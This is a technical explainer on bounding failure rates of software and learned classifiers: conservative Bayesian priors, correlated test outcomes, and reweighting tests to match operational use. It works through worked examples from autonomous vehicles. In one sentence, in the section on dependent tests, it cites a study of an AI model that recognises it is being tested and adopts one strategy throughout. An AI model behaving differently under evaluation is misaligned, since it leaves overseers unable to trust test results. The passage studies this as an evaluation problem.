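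For companies that have driven further and made stronger claims, the extra distance rises to about 66 billion miles and then falls. It falls because, as the claimed rate approaches the engineering goal, the distance required without a fatality grows faster than the distance required after one. The extra distance drops to about 8.9 billion miles when the total reaches about 106 billion. Beyond that total, a record with one fatality is less probable at the goal than at the smallest credible rate, so the worst prior moves the probability θ to the goal and the smallest credible rate no longer matters. The extra distance then rises slightly towards a limit of 1/ε, or about 9.2 billion miles, which does not depend on θ or on the required confidence.

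These distances are impractical for a test programme, but less demanding applications need far fewer miles. With a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile, a claim of 10⁻³ and 90% prior confidence, CBI needs about 830 failure-free miles. Zhao and colleagues think the method is most useful at such levels, and say that finding strong enough evidence for extreme reliability claims about autonomous vehicles is still an unsolved problem.

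### The worst prior for future operation

A prior that is least favourable for one claim may be too favourable for another. Zhao and colleagues (2020) show that the least favourable prior for a confidence bound gives optimistic results when used for the expected failure rate, and vice versa. An assessor therefore needs a separate calculation for the probability of surviving the next m demands.

Salako and Muhammad solved this problem in November 2025 for any number of failures. The assessor divides the possible values of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) into intervals and assigns each a prior probability. For a component with pfd p, the probability of a test record with r failures in n demands is proportional to g(p) = pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, and the probability of that record followed by m successes is proportional to f(p) = (1 − p)ᵐg(p). The probability of surviving the next m demands is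 therefore the average of f over the prior divided by the average of g. The theorem gives the lowest value of this ratio, φ, over all priors that match the assessor's interval probabilities.

The worst prior again puts the probability of each interval at a single point. To find the points, Salako and Muhammad ask how φ would change if the probability in one interval moved slightly. There is no change where the ratio of the derivatives of f and g equals φ. In the notation used here, this ratio is

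h(p) = (1 − p)ᵐ · [r − (n + m)p] / [r − np].

After at least one failure, the equation h(p) = φ has two solutions. The higher one, above r/n, is an attractor. Pfds near it are low enough to fit the test record fairly well but high enough to make future failures likely, so the worst prior puts probability as close to it as the intervals allow. The lower one, below r/(n + m), is a repeller. Pfds near it fit the record and make good future performance likely, so the worst prior moves probability away from them. For the interval that contains the repeller, applying the theorem means checking both ends and using the worse one.

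The solution is called a fixed point because φ determines the two special pfds, these determine the prior, and the φ calculated from that prior must equal the original. A computer can start with a guess for φ, place the probabilities, calculate a new φ and repeat. This converged quickly in every case that Salako and Muhammad checked. Their later paper, *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints* (2026), extends the approach to overlapping ranges and to beliefs about averages.

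### Why a failure requires three intervals

The first interval starts at zero, and the worst prior always puts all of that interval's probability at zero. A failure rules out zero, so that probability then has no weight. If there are only two intervals, all the remaining weight lies in the second, which extends to 1. The worst prior can move that weight towards 1, where the component always fails, so the worst-case probability of future success is zero however many past successes there were.

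A third interval, between the other two, prevents this. Its lower end is above 0, so the failure does not reduce its probability to zero, and its upper end is below 1, so it still allows some chance of future success. The assessor must therefore have evidence that the component is probably very reliable but not perfect.

By the same reasoning, the assessor does not need to be certain of the smallest credible pfd. Suppose the assessor in the invented example assigns a 5% probability to pfds below 10⁻⁶, 70% to those between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and 25% to those above. After one failure, the worst prior loses only the 5% assigned below 10⁻⁶. The number of demands needed to support a pfd below 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence rises from 65,160 to 65,857.

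Salako and Muhammad compare CBI with the uniform prior by splitting that prior into three intervals that meet at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. For a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, they report that CBI requires totals of 46,861, 52,320 and 75,760 demands for zero, one and two failures, while the uniform prior requires 4,602, 9,229 and 13,855.

The published figure for one failure appears to be too low. Recalculating from the theorem gives about 61,140 demands, though it reproduces the other two figures. The published figure corresponds to placing the middle interval's probability at 10⁻⁶. At that test length, placing it at 10⁻⁴ instead lowers the chance of surviving the next 46 demands to about 98.9%, which is below the requirement.

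The comparison also assumes the software is probably very poor, since the uniform prior puts 99.99% of the probability above 10⁻⁴. An assessor with good evidence about the development process would start from stronger beliefs and might need much less testing. The position of the intervals also matters, because if the middle interval extended above about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, no number of successes could meet the requirement after a failure.

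### Is the method too pessimistic?

CBI can be extremely pessimistic when failures accumulate. In the invented example with a smallest credible pfd of 10⁻⁶, every additional failure raises the requirement by about 46,500 demands. A component with a true pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the 10⁻⁴ limit, fails about once in 20,000 demands, which is too often for it ever to satisfy the formula. Under the frequentist calculation, the number of extra demands required per failure falls towards 10,000, so the same component would eventually pass. Zhao and colleagues' results show the same effect. With 43 fatalities, CBI requires 78.9 billion miles to support a claim of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, when the observed rate is one sixteenth of the claimed rate.

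Suppose an assessor was 75% confident before testing that the invented classifier's pfd was no worse than 10⁻³. After 12 errors in 10,000 images, the assessor wants to claim a pfd below 3 × 10⁻³. With a uniform prior, confidence in this claim is above 99.9%. With CBI, it can depend heavily on one belief, the smallest pfd the assessor considers credible.

| Smallest credible pfd | Lowest posterior confidence in a pfd below 3 × 10⁻³ |
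|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.0% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 94.9% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 61.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.002% |

In the last row, the worst prior allows only two pfds, 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻³. The classifier would make about one error in 10,000 images at the first and 30 at the second. Twelve errors fit neither pfd well, but they are about 130,000 times more probable at the second, so almost all the posterior probability falls on it. The prior gives no probability to pfds near 1.2 × 10⁻³, which fit the data best.

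Salako and Muhammad reply that it is misguided to call such results too conservative. The method can only be as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow, and a low figure means that the evidence has not ruled out an unfavourable conclusion. The worst-case prior does not describe the assessor's beliefs. Zhao and colleagues add that a disappointing result can show which evidence is missing and guide further verification.

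The reply is correct about the logic, but the assessor may know more than the few stated beliefs express. Bishop and colleagues concede this about their original method, which could never support a claim stronger than the expert's initial one. They expect that a real expert who saw a long run of successes would find that the worst prior did not represent his views. An assessor would probably find the same of a prior that rules out every pfd near the observed failure rate.

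The assessor can remedy this by stating more beliefs, where there is evidence for them. As the intervals become narrower and more numerous, the CBI result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. Even one more division can make a large difference. Suppose the classifier's assessor sets no smallest credible pfd, but divides the original 75% probability into 25% for a pfd below 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 50% for a pfd between 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The 12 errors can eliminate only the first 25%, and the lowest confidence in a pfd below 3 × 10⁻³ rises from zero to 98.5%. The assessor has to record this division before seeing the test results, because afterwards it would be easy to choose intervals that give the desired answer.

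## When test outcomes depend on one another

The bounds so far assume independent tests, but real failures often come in groups, and a long run of successes may mean only that conditions stayed easy. Dependence changes neither the pfd nor the average number of failures. But with positive dependence, in which each test tends to have the same outcome as the one before it, the number of failures varies more from one test campaign to the next, so the same count supports a weaker claim.

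### Why failures cluster

The inputs on which a program fails often lie close together, in what engineers call a failure region. Inputs from a physical process usually change gradually, so once they enter the region they tend to stay there for several executions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) reviews this cause of dependence between test outcomes and two others. A failure can corrupt the program's internal state, which makes the next execution more likely to fail. The environment can also grow more stressful, for example when an aircraft flies into turbulent weather.

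A classifier without internal state can still fail repeatedly on similar inputs, such as consecutive video frames. Zhao points out that adjacent miles of a road test share a route, weather and traffic. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) adds glare, shadows and sensor interference to these shared conditions. The dependence is rarely complete. According to *Failing to Learn* (2017), object detectors often find an object in one frame and miss it in the next, even when little has moved.

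The test itself can also link the outcomes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers an AI model that infers it is being tested and uses one strategy for the whole evaluation. Every result then depends on that strategy, so further tests can add only limited information.

Clustered errors can be more dangerous than isolated ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that loses an object after nine consecutive missed detections. Five more misses lead to a crash with a stopped car. If a detector missed 0.12% of frames independently, the probability of missing nine particular frames in a row would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁷. If it still missed 0.12% of frames overall but had a 90% chance of another miss after each miss, the probability would be about 5 × 10⁻⁴. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore varied both the share of time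 their simulated vehicle failed to detect the car ahead and the average length of each gap in detection.

### How much information dependent tests contain

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with independent tests. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an approximation, due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, for clusters of m tests:

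design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. The effective sample size is the number of tests divided by the design effect.

Suppose the 10,000 images of the invented classifier were 200 clips of 50 consecutive frames, 180 filmed by day and 20 by night. If ρ were 1, all 50 frames in a clip would have the same outcome, and the test would provide only as much information as 200 independent images. The actual loss of information depends on how the 12 errors were spread across the clips. If they came from 12 different clips, the estimate of ρ is about zero and no information is lost. If all eight night errors came from one clip and the four daytime errors from four others, the estimate is 0.095. This gives a design effect of 5.6, so the test provides as much information as about 1,770 independent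 images.

The effective sample size can shrink much more in real data. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, averages about 45 questions per underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on questions from the same rule averaged 0.90, which reduced the effective sample size to about 130. For a model with 75% accuracy, the margin of error rose from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

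A time-ordered record allows another calculation. In a two-state Markov chain, the probability that the next test fails depends only on whether the last one failed. If c is the correlation between successive outcomes, the variance of the failure count in a long test grows by a factor of

(1 + c)/(1 − c).

Suppose the eight night errors occurred in consecutive frames. Seven of the 12 errors then have another error immediately after them, so the estimated probability that a failure follows a failure is 7/12. This makes c about 0.583 and the variance 3.8 times as large.

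The table shows approximate bounds for the classifier. They come from dividing the numbers of failures and tests by the inflation factor, then applying the exact binomial bound.

| Assumption about the 12 errors | Variance inflation | Effective number of images | 95% upper bound on the pfd (frequentist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 10,000 | 1.94 × 10⁻³ |
| Two-state chain, eight errors in a row | 3.8 | 2,640 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
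| Clips of 50, eight errors in one clip | 5.6 | 1,770 | 3.7 × 10⁻³ |

The last two rows describe the same errors. The chain gives a smaller loss because its run lengths follow a particular distribution, in which runs average 2.4 failures and only about 2% reach eight. When failures are rare, the inflation is close to the mean of the squared group sizes divided by the mean group size. For four single errors and a group of eight, this is 68/12, or about 5.7, which agrees with the clip calculation.

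Both corrected bounds treat the correlation as known, although the estimate depends almost entirely on one clip. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises treating the number of clusters as the main sample size when the claim is about new clusters. In its example, 600 rows in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.6 within each group, contain about as much information as 48 independent rows.

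The effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile. The paper cautions that the effective sample size describes variance and is not an exact replacement for the sample size in a guarantee.

If λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure, the number of failure-free tests needed for a given bound in the two-state chain grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − λ). This adds only 11% when λ is 0.1, but when λ is 0.9, a bound of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence requires about 46,000 tests instead of 4,603. A failure-free record contains no failures from which to estimate λ, so the assessor has to rely on other evidence.

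### The Klotz model

Salako and Zhao use a form of the two-state chain that Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters, the pfd x and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The probability q that a failure follows a success is then fixed, because the overall probability of failure must be x on every test:

x = xλ + (1 − x)q, so q = (1 − λ)x/(1 − x).

| Last outcome | Probability that the next test fails | Probability that the next test succeeds |
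|---|---|---|
| Failure | λ | 1 − λ |
| Success | q | 1 − q |

The correlation between successive outcomes is (λ − x)/(1 − x), which gives three cases:

- If λ = x, the tests are independent.
- If λ > x, dependence is positive, and outcomes cluster.
- If λ < x, dependence is negative, and failures and successes alternate more often than they would by chance.

The probability of n successes in a row is

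(1 − x)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

If test outcomes are independent, q equals x and the probability of passing all n tests is (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ = 1, the component never switches between passing and failing, so q is zero and the probability of passing all n tests is 1 − x, however large n is.

After failures, the order of the record matters as well as the count. Suppose the record starts and ends with a success and has g separate runs of failures, with r failures that directly follow another failure. Its probability is

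(1 − x) · qᵍ · (1 − λ)ᵍ · λʳ · (1 − q)ᵏ,

where k = n − 1 − 2g − r is the number of times a success follows a success. For the classifier with eight consecutive errors, g is 5, r is 7 and k is 9,982. This record is about 10¹⁸ times more probable under the best-fitting chain than under the best-fitting independent model.

### Adding doubt about independence to CBI

An assessor may think test outcomes are independent but not be sure. Salako and Zhao express this doubt with two more prior beliefs, a probability φ₁ that dependence is negative and a probability φ₂ that it is positive. The remainder, 1 − φ₁ − φ₂, is the assessor's confidence in independence.

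*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* combines these beliefs with a complete prior for the pfd and covers only failure-free tests. The later paper needs only the probability θ that the component has met its engineering goal ε, and also covers tests with failures. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) then finds the least favourable prior over pairs of x and λ values.

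After a failure-free test, belief in positive dependence does most damage at a pfd just above the required bound b, with λ = 1. A component of this kind breaks the claim but almost always passes the whole test. If the assessor rules out negative dependence and φ₂ is no more than 1 − θ, the lowest posterior confidence in the bound is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ₂)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ₂(1 − b)].

When φ₂ = 0, this reduces to the earlier CBI formula. Belief in negative dependence has almost no effect on a failure-free assessment. With a pfd of 10⁻⁵, independence already means that only one failure in 100,000 is followed by another, so λ can be only slightly lower.

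### When more successes lower confidence

In the earlier invented example, the assessor was 75% confident that the pfd was no worse than 10⁻⁵ and wanted to claim a pfd below 10⁻⁴. The table adds a 5% belief that test outcomes are positively dependent. The last column changes the goal from 10⁻⁵ to zero, so the assessor is 75% confident that the component has no faults.

| Failure-free demands | Certain of independence, goal 10⁻⁵ | 5% belief in positive dependence, goal 10⁻⁵ | 5% belief in positive dependence, goal zero |
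|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 84.6% | 85.9% |
| 36,000 | 98.7% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 84.7% | 93.7% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 67.0% | 93.8% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9.2% | 93.8% |

In the third column, confidence peaks at 90.4% after about 36,000 demands and then falls towards zero. A component that only just met the goal would fail about five times in 500,000 demands, so it would be unlikely to complete them all without a failure. The perfectly correlated component would still do so with a probability of 0.9999.

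The earlier paper found the same pattern with three complete priors and a 5% belief in each kind of dependence. This doubt made little difference to confidence at first, but confidence later peaked and declined. Salako and Zhao proved that it must eventually fall to zero whenever φ₂ is above zero. Frequentist methods have a similar difficulty. If λ could be 1, no number of successes would rule out a pfd slightly above 10⁻⁴.

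Taken literally, λ = 1 means a component either passes every test or fails every test, which seems far-fetched. Salako and Zhao use it to represent more ordinary problems. The test inputs may be unusually easy, the procedure that generates them may never produce a failing input, or the oracle may miss failures. These are mostly defects in the test, and further successes cannot rule them out. An assessor can investigate them directly, for example by checking the oracle on known failures, and use the results to justify a smaller φ₂.

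Confidence does not decline in this way if the component might be fault-free, because a fault-free component would pass any number of tests. Confidence then rises towards a limit of θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ₂), which is 93.75% in the example. It can reach 95% only if φ₂ is below about 3.9%. This reasoning suits a simple reactor protection system, but it cannot apply to a learned classifier that has already made errors.

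A much smaller doubt about independence can still greatly weaken a strong claim. Salako and Zhao consider 100,000 failure-free tests with an engineering goal of 10⁻⁵. An assessor who is certain of independence can claim a 99% Bayesian upper bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. They report that a 0.35% belief in positive dependence raises this bound to 0.1. They call this a difference of four orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 2,128, slightly more than three orders.

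The true bound may be worse. If θ is 70%, which reproduces the 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, the formula above gives 0.26 for the same 0.35% belief. The bound also rises suddenly as the belief increases. It is still 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ at a belief of 0.2%, but above about 0.26%, the perfectly correlated component alone has more than 1% of the posterior probability, which is the most the assessor can leave for a broken claim, so no small bound is possible. Few assessors could justify choosing 0.2% over 0.3%, so a bound that depends on that choice is fragile.

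### What a few failures change

When λ = 1, a test record cannot contain both successes and failures. A single failure among successes therefore rules out λ = 1, the explanation that caused confidence to fall. Strong positive dependence remains possible, but a component with a high pfd should then fail again before long. Salako and Zhao conclude that confidence can grow towards 1 as more successes follow, so a record with some failures can support a stronger claim than a record with none.

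In the invented example, suppose the assessor keeps the same beliefs, including the 5% probability of positive dependence, adds a smallest credible pfd of 10⁻⁶, and sees one isolated failure. Under the Klotz model, the assessor's confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁴ reaches 95% after about 90,000 demands. An assessor who is certain of independence needs 65,160. With no failures, the first assessor's confidence never exceeds 90.4%.

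In this example, confidence peaks at 99.3% after about 256,000 demands and then falls. If there were still only one failure after a million demands, it would be down to 56%. A component with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ would have failed about ten times by then, so very strong, though imperfect, dependence becomes a plausible explanation for the single failure. The conclusion that confidence approaches 1 therefore holds over a useful range of test lengths, but not as the run of successes grows without limit.

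In an autonomous-vehicle example, Salako and Zhao set a bound of 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile, a goal of 10⁻¹⁰ and a smallest credible rate of 10⁻¹⁵. Each further failure still greatly increased the test distance required, and consecutive failures increased it more than isolated ones.

Sometimes no amount of testing can raise confidence in the bound above zero. This happens if the failures are isolated and φ₂ is at least as large as θ. The worst prior can then assign λ = 1 to every pfd that meets the goal, and a record with both successes and failures rules out all of them. It also happens if some failures are consecutive and φ₁ is at least as large as θ. The worst prior then assigns λ = 0 to the pfds that meet the goal, which makes two failures in a row impossible.

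This is a serious obstacle for a video classifier. An assessor would be almost certain that consecutive frames are positively dependent, so φ₂ would be close to 1 and exceed θ. After one isolated error, frame-by-frame CBI would give zero confidence in any useful bound.

Evidence for an upper limit on λ would remove the obstacle, since the worst prior could no longer include λ = 1. It would also help after a failure-free test. If the assessor in the example could show that λ is at most 0.8, confidence would reach 95% after about 39,400 failure-free demands and keep growing. The limit must be below 1 − ε/b, which is 0.9 here. Otherwise, a long run of successes can still be at least as likely from a dependent component that breaks the claim as from a component at the goal. Failures in earlier tests of the same version could provide the evidence, if the developers had recorded their order.

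### A check with three outcomes

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the same idea to a classifier that decides whether a vehicle's safety monitor should intervene. The paper's Markov chain has three states because it separates false alarms from missed hazards. The probability of each outcome depends on the previous outcome.

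The assessor states a probability η that the tests are i.i.d., meaning that the previous outcome does not affect the next one. The assessor also states a confidence a that the classifier's accuracy is at least 0.9999, both overall and after each kind of outcome. Neither kind of error can have a probability below 10⁻⁹. Salako and Muhammad use numerical optimisation to find the lowest confidence that a failure-free test can give that the probability of failure per classification is below 10⁻².

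The i.i.d. model gave the highest confidence. With any doubt about the i.i.d. assumption, confidence rose at first, then declined and eventually approached zero. Confidence stayed close to the i.i.d. result for longer when η and a were both near 1. Long periods of easy operating conditions could explain a run of successes even if the classifier were unreliable.

An assessor can use the calculation to find the test length at which the independence assumption starts to matter. The calculation does not show how strong the dependence is in a real vehicle, and it covers only tests without failures. Salako and Muhammad list the clustering of operational data by route and weather as one of the remaining limitations.

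### Scenes, sessions and hidden conditions

In a one-step chain, the next outcome depends on the past only through the last outcome. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that this leaves out dependence between tests further apart, and that the Klotz model keeps the type of dependence fixed throughout operation. The model also uses the same λ for the clustering of failures and of successes.

Whether a learned component fails often depends on a condition that lasts for a whole scene, regardless of the last outcome. Suppose glare affects a few of the 50-frame clips, and the classifier fails at random on half the frames in those clips and on none in the other clips. After a correct frame in a clip with glare, the next frame still has a 50% chance of failure. The chain treats that correct frame like any other success, so it predicts a very low chance of failure.

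The chain overstates the effective sample size by a factor of nearly nine. About half of all failures are followed by another failure, so the chain gives a variance inflation of about 3, which makes 10,000 frames equivalent to about 3,400 independent images. The correct design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5, or 25.5, so the frames are equivalent to only about 390. A good estimate of λ therefore does not guarantee a good bound.

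Zhao lists several alternatives and says that none suits every case:

- A hierarchical model gives each scene or session its own failure probability and estimates how much these probabilities vary.
- A hidden-state model includes an unobserved condition, such as glare, that persists for a time and changes the failure probability.
- A block bootstrap repeatedly resamples whole blocks of the record, such as clips, to estimate how much the failure rate varies.

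Each method requires more than the total numbers of failures and tests. Zhao recommends recording the order of the tests, any resets and which cluster each test belongs to, and checking how much the result changes under other assumptions about dependence. Developers can also model the relevant condition directly if they can observe it. Piazzoni and colleagues, for example, suggest separate error models for daylight and night.

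The simplest solution is to treat each clip as one demand, which fails if the classifier gets any frame wrong. The exact binomial bound and the CBI formulas for independent tests then apply, provided the clips are independent draws from real use. In the example, five of the 200 clips contain an error, so the 95% frequentist upper bound on the failure probability is 5.2% per clip. To claim a failure probability below 10⁻³ per clip at the same confidence, the developers would need 2,995 clips without an error, or about 150,000 frames.

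Clips from the same drive may still share weather, streets and a dirty lens. If the 200 clips came from 20 drives and these conditions affected the errors, it would be safer to count drives than clips. Even if the 20 drives were independent and had no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of at least one error per drive would still be 14%.

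## When the tests do not match operational use

A large sample of independent tests still gives a misleading pfd if its mix of demands differs from real use. The invented classifier failed on about 0.04% of its daytime images and 0.8% of its night images. Its overall rate of 1.2 × 10⁻³ applies to a vehicle that takes one image in ten at night. If half the images in real use are taken at night, the estimated pfd rises to about 4.2 × 10⁻³, the average of the day and night rates.

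### Reweighting the test results

Testers can correct for a known mismatch by dividing the demands into classes, such as day and night. Let wᵢ be the share of real demands that fall in class i, and suppose the component failed rᵢ of its nᵢ tests in that class. The stratified estimate of the pfd is

Σ wᵢ · rᵢ/nᵢ, summed over the classes.

If the tests are independent and pᵢ is the true failure probability in class i, the variance of the estimate is

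Σ wᵢ² · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ.

If half the images in operational use are taken at night, the observed rates give an overall estimate with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻³, and the night images account for 99% of its variance. A random sample of about 2,100 images from that use would have given as precise an estimate as the 10,000 images the developers labelled.

Importance sampling extends the correction to tests drawn from any known distribution Q(x) instead of the operational profile P(x). Each failure counts with a weight of P(x)/Q(x), and the estimate is

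(1/n) Σ O(x) · P(x)/Q(x), summed over the n tests.

In the example, a day image has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a night image has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 4 failures on day images count as 2.2 and the 8 on night images count as 40, which again gives 42.2 in 10,000. Large weights make the estimate unstable. A failure on a demand that is 1,000 times rarer in the tests than in use counts as 1,000 failures, and until one occurs the estimate will usually be too low.

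Testers who know the profile in advance can also choose a better mix of images. For half-night use, testing 5,000 day and 5,000 night images would reduce the standard error to 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. The variance is smallest when the number of tests in each class is proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). Here the best mix is about 1,900 day and 8,100 night images, which gives a standard error of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴.

Testing with fewer images matters because people have to label them. *DeepSample* (2024), a study of sampling methods for neural networks, cites the objection that if a sample merely imitates operation, most of the labelled images will be ones an accurate network gets right. To address this problem, *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduces an adaptive method that looks for likely errors while still estimating accuracy. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019)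 considers grouping unlabelled images by the network's confidence and sampling from each group, but finds this fragile because a network can be confidently wrong in conditions unlike its training data.

### A bound from failure-free tests

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, consider a component that has passed all its tests but will face a different mix of demands in operation. Suppose class i makes up a fraction wᵢ of operational demands, and the component fails on a demand from that class with probability pᵢ. Its probability of failure per demand (pfd) in operation is then Σ wᵢpᵢ. With nᵢ tests from each class, the probability of passing them all is the product of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿⁱ over the classes. The upper bound at confidence C is the highest pfd given by any set of pᵢ for which this product is at least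 1 − C.

A simple formula follows when the failure probabilities are small. Since (1 − pᵢ)ⁿⁱ is never greater than exp(−nᵢpᵢ), using the exponential keeps every compatible set and admits a few more, so the result errs on the safe side. Taking logarithms gives the condition

Σ nᵢpᵢ ≤ ln(1/α).

Raising pᵢ by a small amount adds wᵢ times that amount to the pfd and nᵢ times that amount to the left-hand side of the condition. The worst case therefore puts all the failures in the class with the largest ratio of wᵢ to nᵢ, and the frequentist bound on the pfd is

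ln(1/α) · max(wᵢ/nᵢ).

The worst class needs at least ln(1/α) tests, which means five at 99% confidence. With fewer, the formula would require a failure probability above 1 in that class and would overstate the bound. When the tests match real use, wᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/n in every class, and the formula reduces to the standard ln(1/α)/n.

Suppose another classifier passes all 9,000 day tests and all 1,000 night tests, but half of its real use is at night. The ratio of share of use to number of tests is 0.5/9,000 for day and 0.5/1,000 for night, so the larger night ratio determines the bound. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is 3.0 and the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻³, five times the 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ that 10,000 matched tests would give. A matched test of 1,000 day and 1,000 night images would give the same bound, so the other 8,000 day images do not lower it.

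Bishop and Povyakalo also show that an earlier formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger, ln(1/α) · Σ wᵢ²/nᵢ, can give bounds that are too low. In the example, it gives 8.3 × 10⁻⁴. A classifier that never fails by day but fails on 0.2% of night images would have a pfd of 10⁻³, which is above that bound. It would still pass all the tests 13.5% of the time, but a 95% bound should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

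Rare classes cause the largest errors. In Bishop and Povyakalo's numerical example, engineers run 3,000 failure-free tests across five classes. One class is assumed to make up 0.2% of demands, so it receives six tests. The 95% bound is about 10⁻³, but it becomes 40 times higher if that class actually makes up 10.2% of demands. If any class could gain ten percentage points in this way, 300 extra tests of the rare class would limit the worst increase to a factor of about 2.3. Adding 300 tests to every class, or 1,500 in total, would keep the bound at its original value.

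Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002) adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each segment of a program's code runs. In one small example, the bound rose 17-fold when a program tested with a lopsided profile was used more evenly. The method is little help with a typical image classifier, which runs the same code on every image.

### Bounds when some classes contain failures

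When some classes have failures, the pfd estimate is a weighted sum of failure counts, and there is no standard exact bound for such a sum. Health statisticians face the same problem when they adjust death rates for a population's age distribution, with age groups in place of demand classes. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, compare four approximations. Only the Fay–Feuer method maintained its stated confidence level in all their simulations, but nobody has proved that it always does.

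The method starts with the estimate y = Σ uᵢrᵢ and its estimated variance v = Σ uᵢ²rᵢ, where uᵢ = wᵢ/nᵢ. It then adds one imaginary failure in the class with the largest uᵢ, which raises y by that uᵢ and v by its square. The upper bound is the C-quantile of a gamma distribution with the new mean and variance. If the tests produced no failures, the bound reduces to Bishop and Povyakalo's formula.

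If half of the invented classifier's use is at night, the adjusted mean is 4.7 × 10⁻³ and the 95% frequentist bound is 7.4 × 10⁻³. An assessor who wants a guaranteed bound can calculate an exact 97.5% bound for each class and take their weighted average, which gives 8.4 × 10⁻³. The chance that at least one of the two class bounds is wrong is at most 5%. This method becomes very conservative with many classes, because each class needs a much higher confidence level. *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions* (2019) addresses the two-class case directly.

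| Share of night images in use | Estimated pfd | 95% upper bound with the 12 failures (Fay–Feuer) | 95% upper bound if no test had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30% | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 60% | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |

### Profile shares known only within ranges

If the developers know only that between 30% and 60% of real images are taken at night, they can claim a pfd below 8.8 × 10⁻³, the highest bound for any share in that range. With more classes, they have to search the permitted profiles for the one with the highest bound. For a failure-free test, they can instead put the upper limit of each class's share into Bishop and Povyakalo's formula.

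A usage log can supply the range. *Finite-sample certification of coverage regret for budgeted document selection* (2026) does this for a different task. It estimates class shares from unlabelled cases and allows for error in both the shares and the class results. With two classes and M independent logged demands, the true share lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2M)) of the observed share with confidence 1 − δ.

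Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 logged images come from night driving. With 99% confidence, the true share of night images is at most 53.6%. Combining this with a 96% bound on the pfd at that share gives an overall 95% bound of 8.2 × 10⁻³, compared with 7.4 × 10⁻³ when the share is known to be exactly half. This method requires sorting the logged images into day and night, but not checking the classifier's answers.

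A Bayesian assessor can instead calculate the expected share of a class under a whole set of priors. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of m/(s + M) and (m + s)/(s + M), where m is the number of logged demands in the class, M is the total number of logged demands, and s is the weight given to the prior. For the log above and an s of 2, the limits are 49.95% and 50.05%. They show how little the prior matters, but they are much too narrow to serve as confidence limits because they leave out the log's sampling error.

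Limited test evidence can add more uncertainty to a reliability estimate than the operational profile does. For a system of language models that extracts chemical hazard statements, Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of one class vary from 5% to 35% instead of fixing it at 20%. The width of the estimated pfd range grew from 0.026 to 0.038, so most of it came from the limited test evidence. In *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) use two stages of Bayesian inference to treat both the profile and the reliability as uncertain. They apply the method to profiles that differ from the tested one and to profiles that keep changing.

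### Where a profile comes from

Zhao points out that a profile must show how often each situation occurs, as well as which situations are possible. The most direct source of these frequencies is a log of real use. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, propose that manufacturers count how often driving situations occur across a whole fleet, since a single vehicle would take too long to meet them all. When the vehicles move to a new city, the manufacturer would update the counts, estimate the risk again and run extra tests where those tests would reduce the risk most.

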